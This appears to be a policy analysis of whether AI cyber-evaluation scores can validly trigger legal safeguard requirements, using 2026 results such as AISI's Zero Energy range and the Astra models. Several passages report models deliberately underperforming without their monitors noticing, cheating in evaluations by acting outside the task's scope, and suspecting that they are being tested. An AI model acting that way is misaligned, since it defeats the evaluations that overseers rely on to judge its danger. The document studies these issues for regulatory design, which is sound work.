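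OpenAI also had experts test Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The model found previously unknown flaws in both. It combined the browser flaws into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. This is strong evidence for the first condition, because the targets were real software and nobody had told the model where the flaws were. But the condition refers to "many" systems, and someone at OpenAI had to judge whether these results were enough.

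On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra met the threshold. It had already delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. On 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, at first limiting advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

### The UK's test of a simulated company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published separate evidence on 1 December. Its test, Zero Energy, is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the test aims to find out whether models can discover and exploit a way through a business network without help when the designers have not deliberately left one. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in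 five hours* that AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI thought the results supported the Critical rating, particularly the second condition, but they did not trigger it. OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical three months earlier, and had given GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating when it launched that model in November. No rule attaches a legal or contractual consequence to solving Zero Energy, but the range is a good example of what a regulator would have to establish before attaching one.

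AISI turned off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. That was the right choice for measuring capability, since safeguards could hide an ability that someone who stole the model might still use. It also suits a rule for deciding whether a model needs safeguards. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on. Assessing that also requires knowing how well the safeguards work. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick GPT-6 Astra into giving forbidden cyber help, the model itself refused 91.5 per cent of requests, and OpenAI adds further filters in public use.

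The test network had automated security controls but nobody watching for intruders. Staff at a real company might notice a 15-hour attack and stop it, or they might miss it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the test therefore doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access on a live network. A rule that treated success on the test as proof that a model could defeat a defended company would risk false positives.

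A setup error is a bigger problem for the Critical rating's second condition. The models started with more access to internal systems than AISI intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold, although they had no passwords or other login credentials. The result is good evidence that they can find their way through a hardened network once inside, but much weaker evidence that they can get in, which an attack "from start to finish" would normally require. AISI's claim of support for the rating therefore seems a little too strong on this test alone, though OpenAI's browser attack partly supplies the missing evidence. Unlike a state with a bad breath sample, AISI can repeat the test under the right conditions, and it plans to test the two starting points separately.

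Other features made the test harder than a real attack. The models had no internet access, which human attackers would use to look things up and download tools. AISI had allowed internet access in some earlier tests, but in August it reported that AI agents had used it to act against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter controls that followed. Making a dangerous test safer can make it less realistic. The network was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search.

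According to Thesis9, AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes what the models can do on this range, where more time or better tools could only help. The models could do worse against real companies, because some of those have defenders.

The 12 successes also say less about other networks than they seem to. If the runs are independent, the lower 95 per cent bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is:

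0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

The model would therefore probably solve Zero Energy at least 78 per cent of the time. But every run used the same network, so the sample size is one for estimating how many hardened networks the model could compromise. The firearms studies had a milder version of this problem, because they made thousands of comparisons but used only a few dozen guns.

Results from other tests make it less likely that the Zero Energy result was a fluke. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security firm Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in the firm's FrontierCyber test, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both tests rank the two models in the same order, as expected if they measure a common ability, but neither establishes the score at which the danger becomes severe.

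### How benchmarks define and sample an ability

Few researchers have checked AI evaluations the way an employer has to check a hiring test. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots. Many of the benchmarks were presented as measuring something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, that researchers define in different ways. About 27 per cent relied on convenience sampling, which means using material because it is easy to get. For example, a benchmark might reuse problems from a school mathematics contest that bans calculators. Those problems use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score does not show that a model can handle harder arithmetic.

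*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) also reports that only 16 per cent of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. This omission would matter in any rule with a cut-off. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 86 out of 226 on FrontierCyber, or 38 per cent. The 95 per cent interval is about 32 to 44 per cent if the challenges are a random sample of the ones that matter. If a legal duty began at 40 per cent, that score would be poor evidence that the model was below the threshold.

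A benchmark can also become so easy that it no longer separates the best models. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study that found high or very high saturation, meaning the top models' scores had bunched together, in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. The top scores on New York's police exam bunched together in the same way.

### Estimating validity with statistics

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) tries to estimate the abilities behind benchmark scores, using results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. Psychologists do something similar with people. If people who do well on one verbal test tend to do well on others, a statistical model can explain the pattern with fewer underlying abilities than there are tests. With language models, the main "ability" this method finds looks like a proxy for size, because bigger models tend to do better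 at almost everything.

Computer scientists have usually predicted scores from size, but they ignore measurement error in the benchmarks. Kearns combined the two approaches. In his model, size affects several separate abilities, and the scores reflect those abilities plus measurement error. This model fitted the data better than the psychologists' method, by measures that favor simplicity, and predicted scores on new benchmarks more accurately than the computer scientists' method.

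This is useful evidence that several benchmarks can share something more specific than size. But Kearns predicted benchmark scores from other benchmark scores. If every mathematics benchmark used convenient numbers, their scores could agree closely and all overstate how well models do arithmetic. The Uniform Guidelines would require more, since even an employer that relies on construct validity has to show that the test is related to job performance.

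*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that "dangerous capability" is a single property. It tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological hazards, measuring what each model knew, how well it resisted attempts to extract dangerous help, and how usable its answers were when those attempts succeeded. The correlations between these measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. With only 12 models, even the highest would narrowly miss the 0.05 significance level that the EEOC applies to hiring tests. The measures may still be related, but it would be unwise to substitute one for the others.

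Jin and colleagues also compared the AI judge that scored the models' answers with three human experts. The judge ranked answers in a broadly similar order, but on a 100-point scale its scores averaged 23.8 points higher than the experts' for resistance and 18.4 points higher for harm. If a legal duty began at a harm score of 60, an answer that the experts would score at 45 would get about 63 from the judge and trigger the duty. Inflated resistance scores would make a model look safer than it is. They sensibly use the judge only to rank models, but a legal cut-off needs scores that mean the same thing whoever assigns them.

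### Checking scores against what people can do

To test whether a benchmark predicts real use, researchers can give some people access to a model and compare them with people without it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, with 1,298 participants and written medical cases. The models alone identified a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time, but people using them did so less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than people who used whatever other sources they liked. Some model users left out important details, and others missed the right answer among the model's suggestions.

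In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a comparable trial of a dangerous capability, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone for laboratory tasks like those needed to make a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. Models of that period did well on written biology tests, so the result is a reason not to treat those scores as a measure of how much a model helps a beginner in a laboratory.

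But the trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. The models were also much weaker than those of late 2026, so the trial is better evidence of a gap between written tests and practical help than of a lasting limit on that help.

The gap is probably smaller for Zero Energy, because the model does the work itself and no beginner has to follow its advice. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model, not Astra, breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. The breach showed that a model could compromise a real company by itself, but one incident can't establish which test scores predict such events.

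### Weak elicitation, cheating and models that recognise a test

A test can underestimate a model if the evaluator does not give it enough time, suitable tools or good instructions. AISI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time or different prompting, so its failures do not prove that it lacked the ability. Scores also depend on the exact version of a model. AISI found that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview did better than the version it first tested, and was the first to complete both of AISI's earlier ranges. If a rule imposes duties only above a certain score, a developer has little incentive to try hard to get a higher score.

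A model may also do badly on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without its monitors noticing. This is evidence that the model can hide an ability under pressure, but not that it normally does. Still, a low score is now weaker evidence of safety, even when the model's written reasoning shows no sign of deliberate underperformance.

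Cheating, by contrast, can inflate scores. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 per cent of runs in its cyber evaluations and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. AISI counted as cheating any action outside the task's scope or explicitly forbidden. If a model gets the answer by breaking into the scoring system, it has not shown the skill the task was meant to measure. It may have shown a more worrying one, so an evaluator should record the attempt separately instead of just marking the run as a pass or a fail.

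PCAST's idea of hiding test samples among real cases is hard to apply to a model that looks for signs of a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

The 96 per cent figure is most troubling for tests of behaviour, because a model that suspects a test might behave well only during the test. It matters less for a range like Zero Energy, where a model can't succeed without the necessary skill, although it could still fail on purpose. The figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 could tell tests from real work, because it doesn't measure how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. If the model rarely does so there, good results on tests of behaviour are much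 weaker evidence than if it suspects a test almost everywhere, in which case its behaviour in evaluations may be a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

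## What the precedents require of an AI evaluation trigger

Suppose a state prohibits the release of any AI model that completes at least 40 of the 100 tasks in an official cyber evaluation, unless the developer adds safeguards such as filters on hacking requests and identity checks on users. In each task, the model must attack a piece of software or a simulated network without human help. A developer's new model completes 43 tasks.

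The hiring, forensic and drunk-driving cases don't govern AI evaluation triggers, so applying them here is an argument by analogy. A few researchers have made parts of that argument and are named where those parts appear, and the rest is inference from the cases.

### Who has to justify the score

The state uses the score of 43 to impose a duty, much as an employer uses a test to turn down an applicant or a prosecutor offers a fingerprint match as evidence. The state should therefore have to show that models with such scores can attack real networks. If the model had scored 31, the developer might cite the score as proof that no safeguards were needed. The developer would then be drawing the conclusion, so it should have to show that models with such scores can't do serious damage. Evidence for one conclusion may not support the other. If every task is extremely hard, a high score is alarming,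 but a model could fail most of the tasks and still be able to break into an ordinary company.

Mukundan and colleagues also put the burden on the institution that relies on an inference. They wrote about AI systems that judge people, and they derived the duty from the right to privacy that India's Supreme Court recognised in 2017. A company defending a product can't use that reasoning. But the burden can be justified more simply here, because whoever relies on a score is best placed to say what it is supposed to mean.

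If the experts are evenly divided, neither side can prove its claim, so the legislature has to choose which result applies by default. OpenAI chose caution in August 2026, when it tightened security around Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level. A state could write the same default into law, but it should then say that it is imposing safeguards because of doubt about the model, instead of presenting the 43 as proof of danger.

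PCAST's distinction between foundational validity and validity as applied suggests how to divide the work of proving a test valid. The state chose the test, so it should show that the test works in general. If the developer runs the test itself, it should show that it did so properly, because it holds the model and the logs.

### What the evaluation measures

Under the Uniform Guidelines, a test's name is not evidence of what it measures, and the same should apply to a test called a "cyber evaluation". The state has to say what it thinks a score of 40 on that test means. It might mean that the model can break into a well-defended company's systems by itself, or that it can help a beginner do so, and these claims need different tests. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that models' knowledge of hacking does not translate directly into success on hacking exercises.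 *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) tests these separately, using practical exercises to judge whether a model can create new attacks and question-and-answer tests to judge how much it knows.

The state also has to decide whether to test the model or the product built around it. Jin and colleagues found that filters in the services around commercial models silently blocked replies at rates of up to 78.6 per cent. For this rule, the evaluators should test the model without such filters, as AISI did with Zero Energy.

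Content validity is probably the state's best approach. The state could list what attackers do when they break into companies, much as an employer lists the duties of a job, and draw the test's tasks from that list. The hard part is including the things that make real attacks fail. AISI wrote that its earlier ranges lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts. On such a network, a model can set off every alert without lowering its score.

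### What would count as evidence

An employer can compare test scores with later job performance, but a state can't release models without safeguards to see how many break-ins follow. The nearest substitute is to let models attack real software, with the owner's permission, in a sealed environment where evaluators can see whether the attack worked. The models should also face flaws they can't have read about. For *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), researchers attested that no solution to the particular flaws was public. If models that score above 40 on the official test usually succeed on such targets, and models that score below 40 usually don't, the state has something close to a criterion-related study. Agreement among several benchmarks is weaker evidence because, as Mukundan and colleagues point out, they may all share the same bias.

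Several authors have already compared AI evaluation with older fields of measurement. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) concerns hidden marks that identify AI-generated content. It warns that legislators are writing these watermarks into regulation before anyone has validated them to the standard courts use, as happened with bite marks and hair comparison. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that regulators who depend on benchmark scores must attend to the benchmarks' validity. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) goes furthest, calling weak validity a "governance failure" when people use a score for safety certification or regulatory claims. It also sensibly treats agreement between scorers as much less important if the benchmark doesn't measure what the regulation is about.

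### How many models it takes to measure the misses

To estimate the false negative rate, the state needs models that it knows have the ability. It must know this from evidence other than the official test, such as a successful attack on real software. Otherwise it would be like the firearms examiner who cited convictions in his cases as proof of his accuracy.

Suppose it finds 20 such models and the test flags all 20. The observed miss rate is zero, but PCAST's formula for the upper 95 per cent bound gives:

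1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A test that misses one capable model in seven would still flag all 20 of 20 capable models about one time in twenty. If the test flags only 18 of the 20, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 28 per cent.

| Models known to have the ability | Missed | Upper 95% bound on the miss rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 20 | 2 | 28% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

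These bounds assume that the models are independent cases, but 20 advanced models wouldn't be. Several might be successive versions from one developer, or share training data and methods. If the test can't detect one developer's style of attack, it may miss all of that developer's models. *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies* (2019) makes the same criticism of PCAST, which treated comparisons as independent although the studies reused examiners and test items.

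A standard correction from survey sampling gives a rough idea of the damage. With *n* models in families of *m*, and a correlation ρ between results within a family, the sample is worth about as much as this many independent models:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Twenty models in four families of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, are equivalent to 20 / 3, or fewer than seven, independent cases. The bound after a perfect result is then about 36 per cent. If models in the same family always gave the same result, there would be only four independent cases and the bound would be 53 per cent. Nobody knows the real correlation. Running the test a hundred times on each model would not help, because the extra runs would give more information about those 20 models but none about the next developer's.

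The choice of models also matters. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) found that forensic studies relied on self-selected, unrepresentative examiners, and a validation study that relied on models volunteered by their developers would have a similar problem. To measure false positives, the state needs models that cannot carry out a serious attack. Old, weak models would make the test look excellent because they would fail almost everything, so the useful ones are those that can nearly carry out such an attack.

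### What a low score proves about a strong model

Forensic scientists and judges worry most about false positives, but a cyber trigger has to limit false negatives at least as carefully. If the test wrongly flags a harmless model, the developer pays for safeguards and some customers lose access. If it misses a dangerous one, anyone who can use the model may be able to attack a hospital. False positives can also weaken security. OpenAI argues that models with advanced cyber skills should help defenders find flaws before attackers do, and safeguards on a model that poses little threat may hinder that work.

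The chance that a low-scoring model is dangerous also depends on how likely that was before the test. Call that earlier probability *d*, the miss rate *f*, and the share of harmless models that score below the mark *s*. Then:

Probability of danger after a low score = *df* / (*df* + (1 − *d*)*s*)

The table assumes that 90 per cent of harmless models score below 40 and uses the two bounds for 20 independent models as the miss rates.

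| Probability of danger before the test | After a low score, if the test misses 14% | After a low score, if it misses 28% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 2% | 3% |
| 50% | 13% | 24% |
| 80% | 38% | 56% |

A low score is therefore fairly reassuring about a small model that nobody expected to be dangerous, but much less so about a successor to a model that has already broken into a hardened network.

How reassuring a low score has to be depends on how bad each of the two mistakes is relative to the other. If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is *L* times as bad as putting safeguards on a harmless one, safeguards are worth having whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1 / (1 + *L*). Suppose a legislature decides that *L* is 20, so the threshold is just under 5 per cent. A low score then clears the model that started at 10 per cent, even at the higher miss rate, but doesn't clear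 the model that started at 50 per cent at either rate. To clear that model, the state would have to show a miss rate below 4.5 per cent. That would require a perfect result on 66 independent models with the ability, and there may never be that many at one time.

So on these assumptions, the developer of a leading model couldn't rely on the test alone to avoid safeguards. It would need other evidence, such as outside experts trying and failing to get the model to attack real software.

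### Why the mark is 40

SEPTA showed that people who passed its run did better than people who failed, but not that 12 minutes was the right limit. A state could make the same mistake by comparing models that score 80 with models that score 5. To defend a cutoff of 40, it needs some evidence of what models that score in the thirties and forties can do outside the test, and there might be only two or three such models.

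The choice of tasks can also determine whether a model crosses the line. According to Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the challenges the firm labelled Easy, 30 per cent of the Medium, 39 per cent of the Hard and none of the Elite. At those rates, it would score about 51 on a test of 50 Easy and 50 Hard tasks, but about 31 on a test of 80 Hard and 20 Elite tasks. The labels don't reliably rank difficulty for the models either, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones. A mark of 40 is meaningful only for one fixed set of tasks, or for sets that the evaluators have shown to be equally hard.

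A model's result also depends on how the test is scored. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps but never finished, so it scores zero if only complete attacks count and half marks if steps count. Complete attacks seem closer to the harm the rule is meant to prevent, but partial progress is a useful warning, because a slightly better successor, or the same model with human help on one step, may finish.

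A model that succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts will probably fail a single attempt, but it has a 96 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in nine independent attempts. An attacker can also try repeatedly, perhaps cheaply. Thesis9 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The number of attempts in the test should therefore reflect how many an attacker could afford, which would be easier to defend than a round number chosen for convenience.

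The number of dangerous models the state should be willing to miss is still a policy judgement, and a regulator shouldn't hide it in a technical appendix.

### Whether the developer ran the test properly

Even a valid test can give a bad result on a particular run, so a record of the run should identify the exact version of the model, the tools and instructions it had, the computing budget, and whether any safeguards were active. In AISI's published comparison, some models had ten runs with the full budget and others had five. That is reasonable in research, but a legal rule should fix the number of runs so that developers can't choose the conditions that suit them.

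A developer could also repeat the test until it gets the result it wants. Suppose a model would complete 44 per cent of the tasks that the state might have chosen. On a random set of 100 tasks, it has about an 18 per cent chance of scoring below 40. If the developer can try three different random sets and report only the lowest score, the chance rises to about 45 per cent. Like an employer under the Uniform Guidelines, the developer should have to report every attempt, including any official run it abandoned.

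If the scoring program added up the task results wrongly and the logs still exist, the evaluators can correct the score, as New Jersey did with the Alcotest's storage error. If they can't reconstruct the result, the developer should have to run the test again. A model is much easier to retest than a driver, provided someone has kept a copy of the version that was tested.

### Who may inspect it

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* says that the design, scoring and difficulty of an evaluation must be clear, and ideally open for the wider community to inspect. But once the tasks in a cyber test are public, developers can train on them, even by accident, and would-be attackers can study them.

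In *Chun*, each side's experts examined the breath machine's code. As a compromise, a developer affected by the cyber rule could likewise have its own expert inspect the tasks and scoring program under a duty of confidentiality. The state could publish old tasks when it replaces them. Inspectors can miss things, as they did in *Chun*, but they might find a task that a model can pass by exploiting a fault in the scoring.

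Outsiders also need to see the reasoning that links the score to harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 25 per cent for third-party validation of its risk models, because the company's own safety advisory group reviews and approves them. If a state adopted a developer's threshold without checking the risk model behind it, the public would have no more reason to trust the threshold than before.

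### When the validation expires

The Uniform Guidelines set no expiry date for a validation study, which suits jobs that change slowly, but AI systems change quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's estimates of the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time a human expert needs. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to every 4.7 months. At the slower rate, tasks become about 2.8 times as long in a year, and at the faster rate nearly six times. By the time a year-long validation study was finished, developers might have stopped releasing the models it tested.

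As models improve, a low score becomes weaker evidence that a new model is safe, even if the test works as well as before. The prior probability that the model is dangerous is higher, which moves it down the table of low scores above.

Mukundan and colleagues would require revalidation after specified changes, such as a new model, population or workflow. For a cyber test, the list might include a new kind of tool for AI agents, a leak of the tasks, scores that bunch near the top, or a real attack by a model that the test had cleared. A short expiry date would also help, because some of these changes may go unnoticed. If the date passes with no new study, the state could keep requiring safeguards for models with high scores but stop treating low scores as clearance. If the whole rule lapsed instead, a regulator could end it by failing to revalidate the test.

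### A Validity Case for the rule

Mukundan and colleagues use the term "Validity Case" for a reasoned account of the evidence for each claim that supports a decision. It would put the answers to such questions in one place. The institution has to state the claim and explain why the observations support it, what could undermine the inference, why the evidence applies in this setting, and how far anyone may rely on it. It also has to say who must answer a challenge and what would require a change. A designated assessor then decides whether the evidence supports the use. The assessor should be independent if the consequences are severe or the institution has an incentive to get a particular answer.

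They describe four possible findings, each with its own response. The last column extends their proposal, which was about decisions about individual people, to the cyber rule.

| Finding | Response they propose | What it could mean for the cyber rule |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reformulate or withdraw it | Replace "dangerous cyber ability" with a stated kind of attack |
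| The claim is meaningful but the evidence is insufficient | Get better evidence, narrow the use or withhold reliance | Use a high score to require more testing, and don't let a low score clear a model |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Permit only that use | Rely on the score for models that act alone, and not for help to beginners |
| The evidence contradicts the claim | Suspend reliance and reconsider past decisions | Re-examine cleared models after one of them attacks a real company |

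The second finding has different consequences in the two settings. Mukundan and colleagues say that when an employer can't show that a score measures diligence, the uncertainty must not count as proof of bad character. But a legislature can reasonably require safeguards for a model while it is uncertain what the model's score measures.

They also reject the idea that one accuracy figure could establish validity for every use, and warn assessors against averaging away a serious weakness. That is good advice for a cyber test, where flawless scoring wouldn't make up for the lack of a link to real attacks. But nobody has yet shown that a Validity Case improves decisions. They say that a completed template gives no assurance by itself, and that the method needs empirical testing to check whether assessors reach consistent and reasoned conclusions.

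### Defining the trigger as the score

A legislature could avoid most of these arguments by copying the per se drunk-driving laws. The statute would require safeguards for any model scoring 40 or more, and a developer could dispute how someone ran the test but not whether its model was dangerous. Everyone would know the rule in advance, and the state wouldn't need a new panel of experts for every release.

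A threshold based on computing power gives even more certainty. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the thresholds in the EU AI Act and a since-revoked US executive order as proxies for capability. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the computing needed for a model's initial training as its example of how a proxy can go wrong. It adds that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area despite poor scores on general benchmarks. A trigger based on general benchmark scores could therefore miss such a system, just as a computing threshold could.

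Defining a violation by a test result moves the question of validity from the courts to the legislature, which still has to answer it. Supporters of a breath limit can point to studies of crash risk, but no similar study relates scores on cyber evaluations to attacks. Drivers also mostly have to drink less to lower their reading, which is the purpose of the law, whereas a developer can lower a score by making the model fail the official tasks while leaving it just as dangerous elsewhere.

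For that reason, a per se trigger should work in one direction only. California kept its charge of driving under the influence alongside the per se offence, so a driver under the limit can still be guilty if the prosecution proves impairment. Under a similar cyber law, a score of 40 would be conclusive against the developer, but the state could still require safeguards below that score by proving the danger another way, such as with a working attack on a hardened browser.

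### Whether validation would paralyse the rule

The 2026 attack on the Uniform Guidelines is a warning to anyone who wants to attach validation duties to a new rule. The Office of Legal Counsel objected to the cost of studies and litigation, and said that such demands made employers less willing to try new practices. Its constitutional argument concerned pressure to make decisions by race, which has no counterpart in a test of software, but its practical objections apply rather well to AI evaluation triggers.

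A large developer could dispute the sample of models, the choice of tasks and the cutoff score, one after another, while it kept selling the model. Regulators would have a reason to avoid better tests, since each improvement would need a new study. A state that had to wait for 66 independent models before acting would never act.

But the office's remedy, a presumption that aptitude tests are job related, would suit the cyber rule poorly. In hiring, the presumption favours the employer, who is normally the only one relying on the test. Under the cyber rule, the state relies on high scores and developers rely on low ones. If any plausible test were good enough, the same test could justify a needless burden on one model and the release of a dangerous one.

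Existing law has better ways to keep a rule working while the evidence improves. A state could allow interim use of a promising test, as section 5J of the Guidelines does, and publish a deadline for finishing the validation. It could also hold a single proceeding on the official test's validity, as Minnesota did for breath-test software. The result would bind every developer that had no new evidence, so the test's validity would not be retried at each release. The safeguards could stay in force in the meantime.

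The strength of the evidence required should also depend on the consequences of the score. Modest evidence may justify another week of testing or closer monitoring. A permanent ban on release or a certificate that a model is safe would need much more. This would leave the state some room for error in its first version of the test, if it started with consequences it could reverse.

### Where the analogies fail

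Employers can sometimes study thousands of workers, and fingerprint researchers can recruit more examiners, but there are few advanced AI models, and they are closely related. Waiting for more models won't solve this, because by the time there are enough with a given ability to make a precise estimate, the newest ones will probably have abilities that the test never covered.

The true answer is also harder to get. Researchers who fire a gun know which gun marked the bullet, but evaluators can't safely test whether a model could bring down a real company by letting it try, and even a simulation carries some risk. After the incident it reported in August, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and it was not ready to resume most of its evaluation work until about 1 October 2026. A law that depended on those tests would have needed a rule for the weeks when nobody could run them.

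Hiring tests also depend on candidates trying to do well. An applicant may exaggerate her conscientiousness, but she has little reason to pretend that she can't repair a pump. Under the cyber rule, however, a developer benefits from a low score, and the model itself may be able to underperform on purpose. Breath machines don't have this problem, because the air they measure can't try to change the result. A larger validation study wouldn't solve the problem for AI models if those in the study performed as well as they could and the next model tested underperformed.

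*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses a safety case with this weakness. If a model can deliberately underperform, every statement about its ability contains an error that nobody can measure. The safety case therefore relies on controls that don't depend on measured ability, such as checks on the code an AI agent produces. A state could require such controls for every advanced model, whatever its score. It would then have less need to prove what the score means, but it would impose controls on some harmless models that a good test would have exempted.
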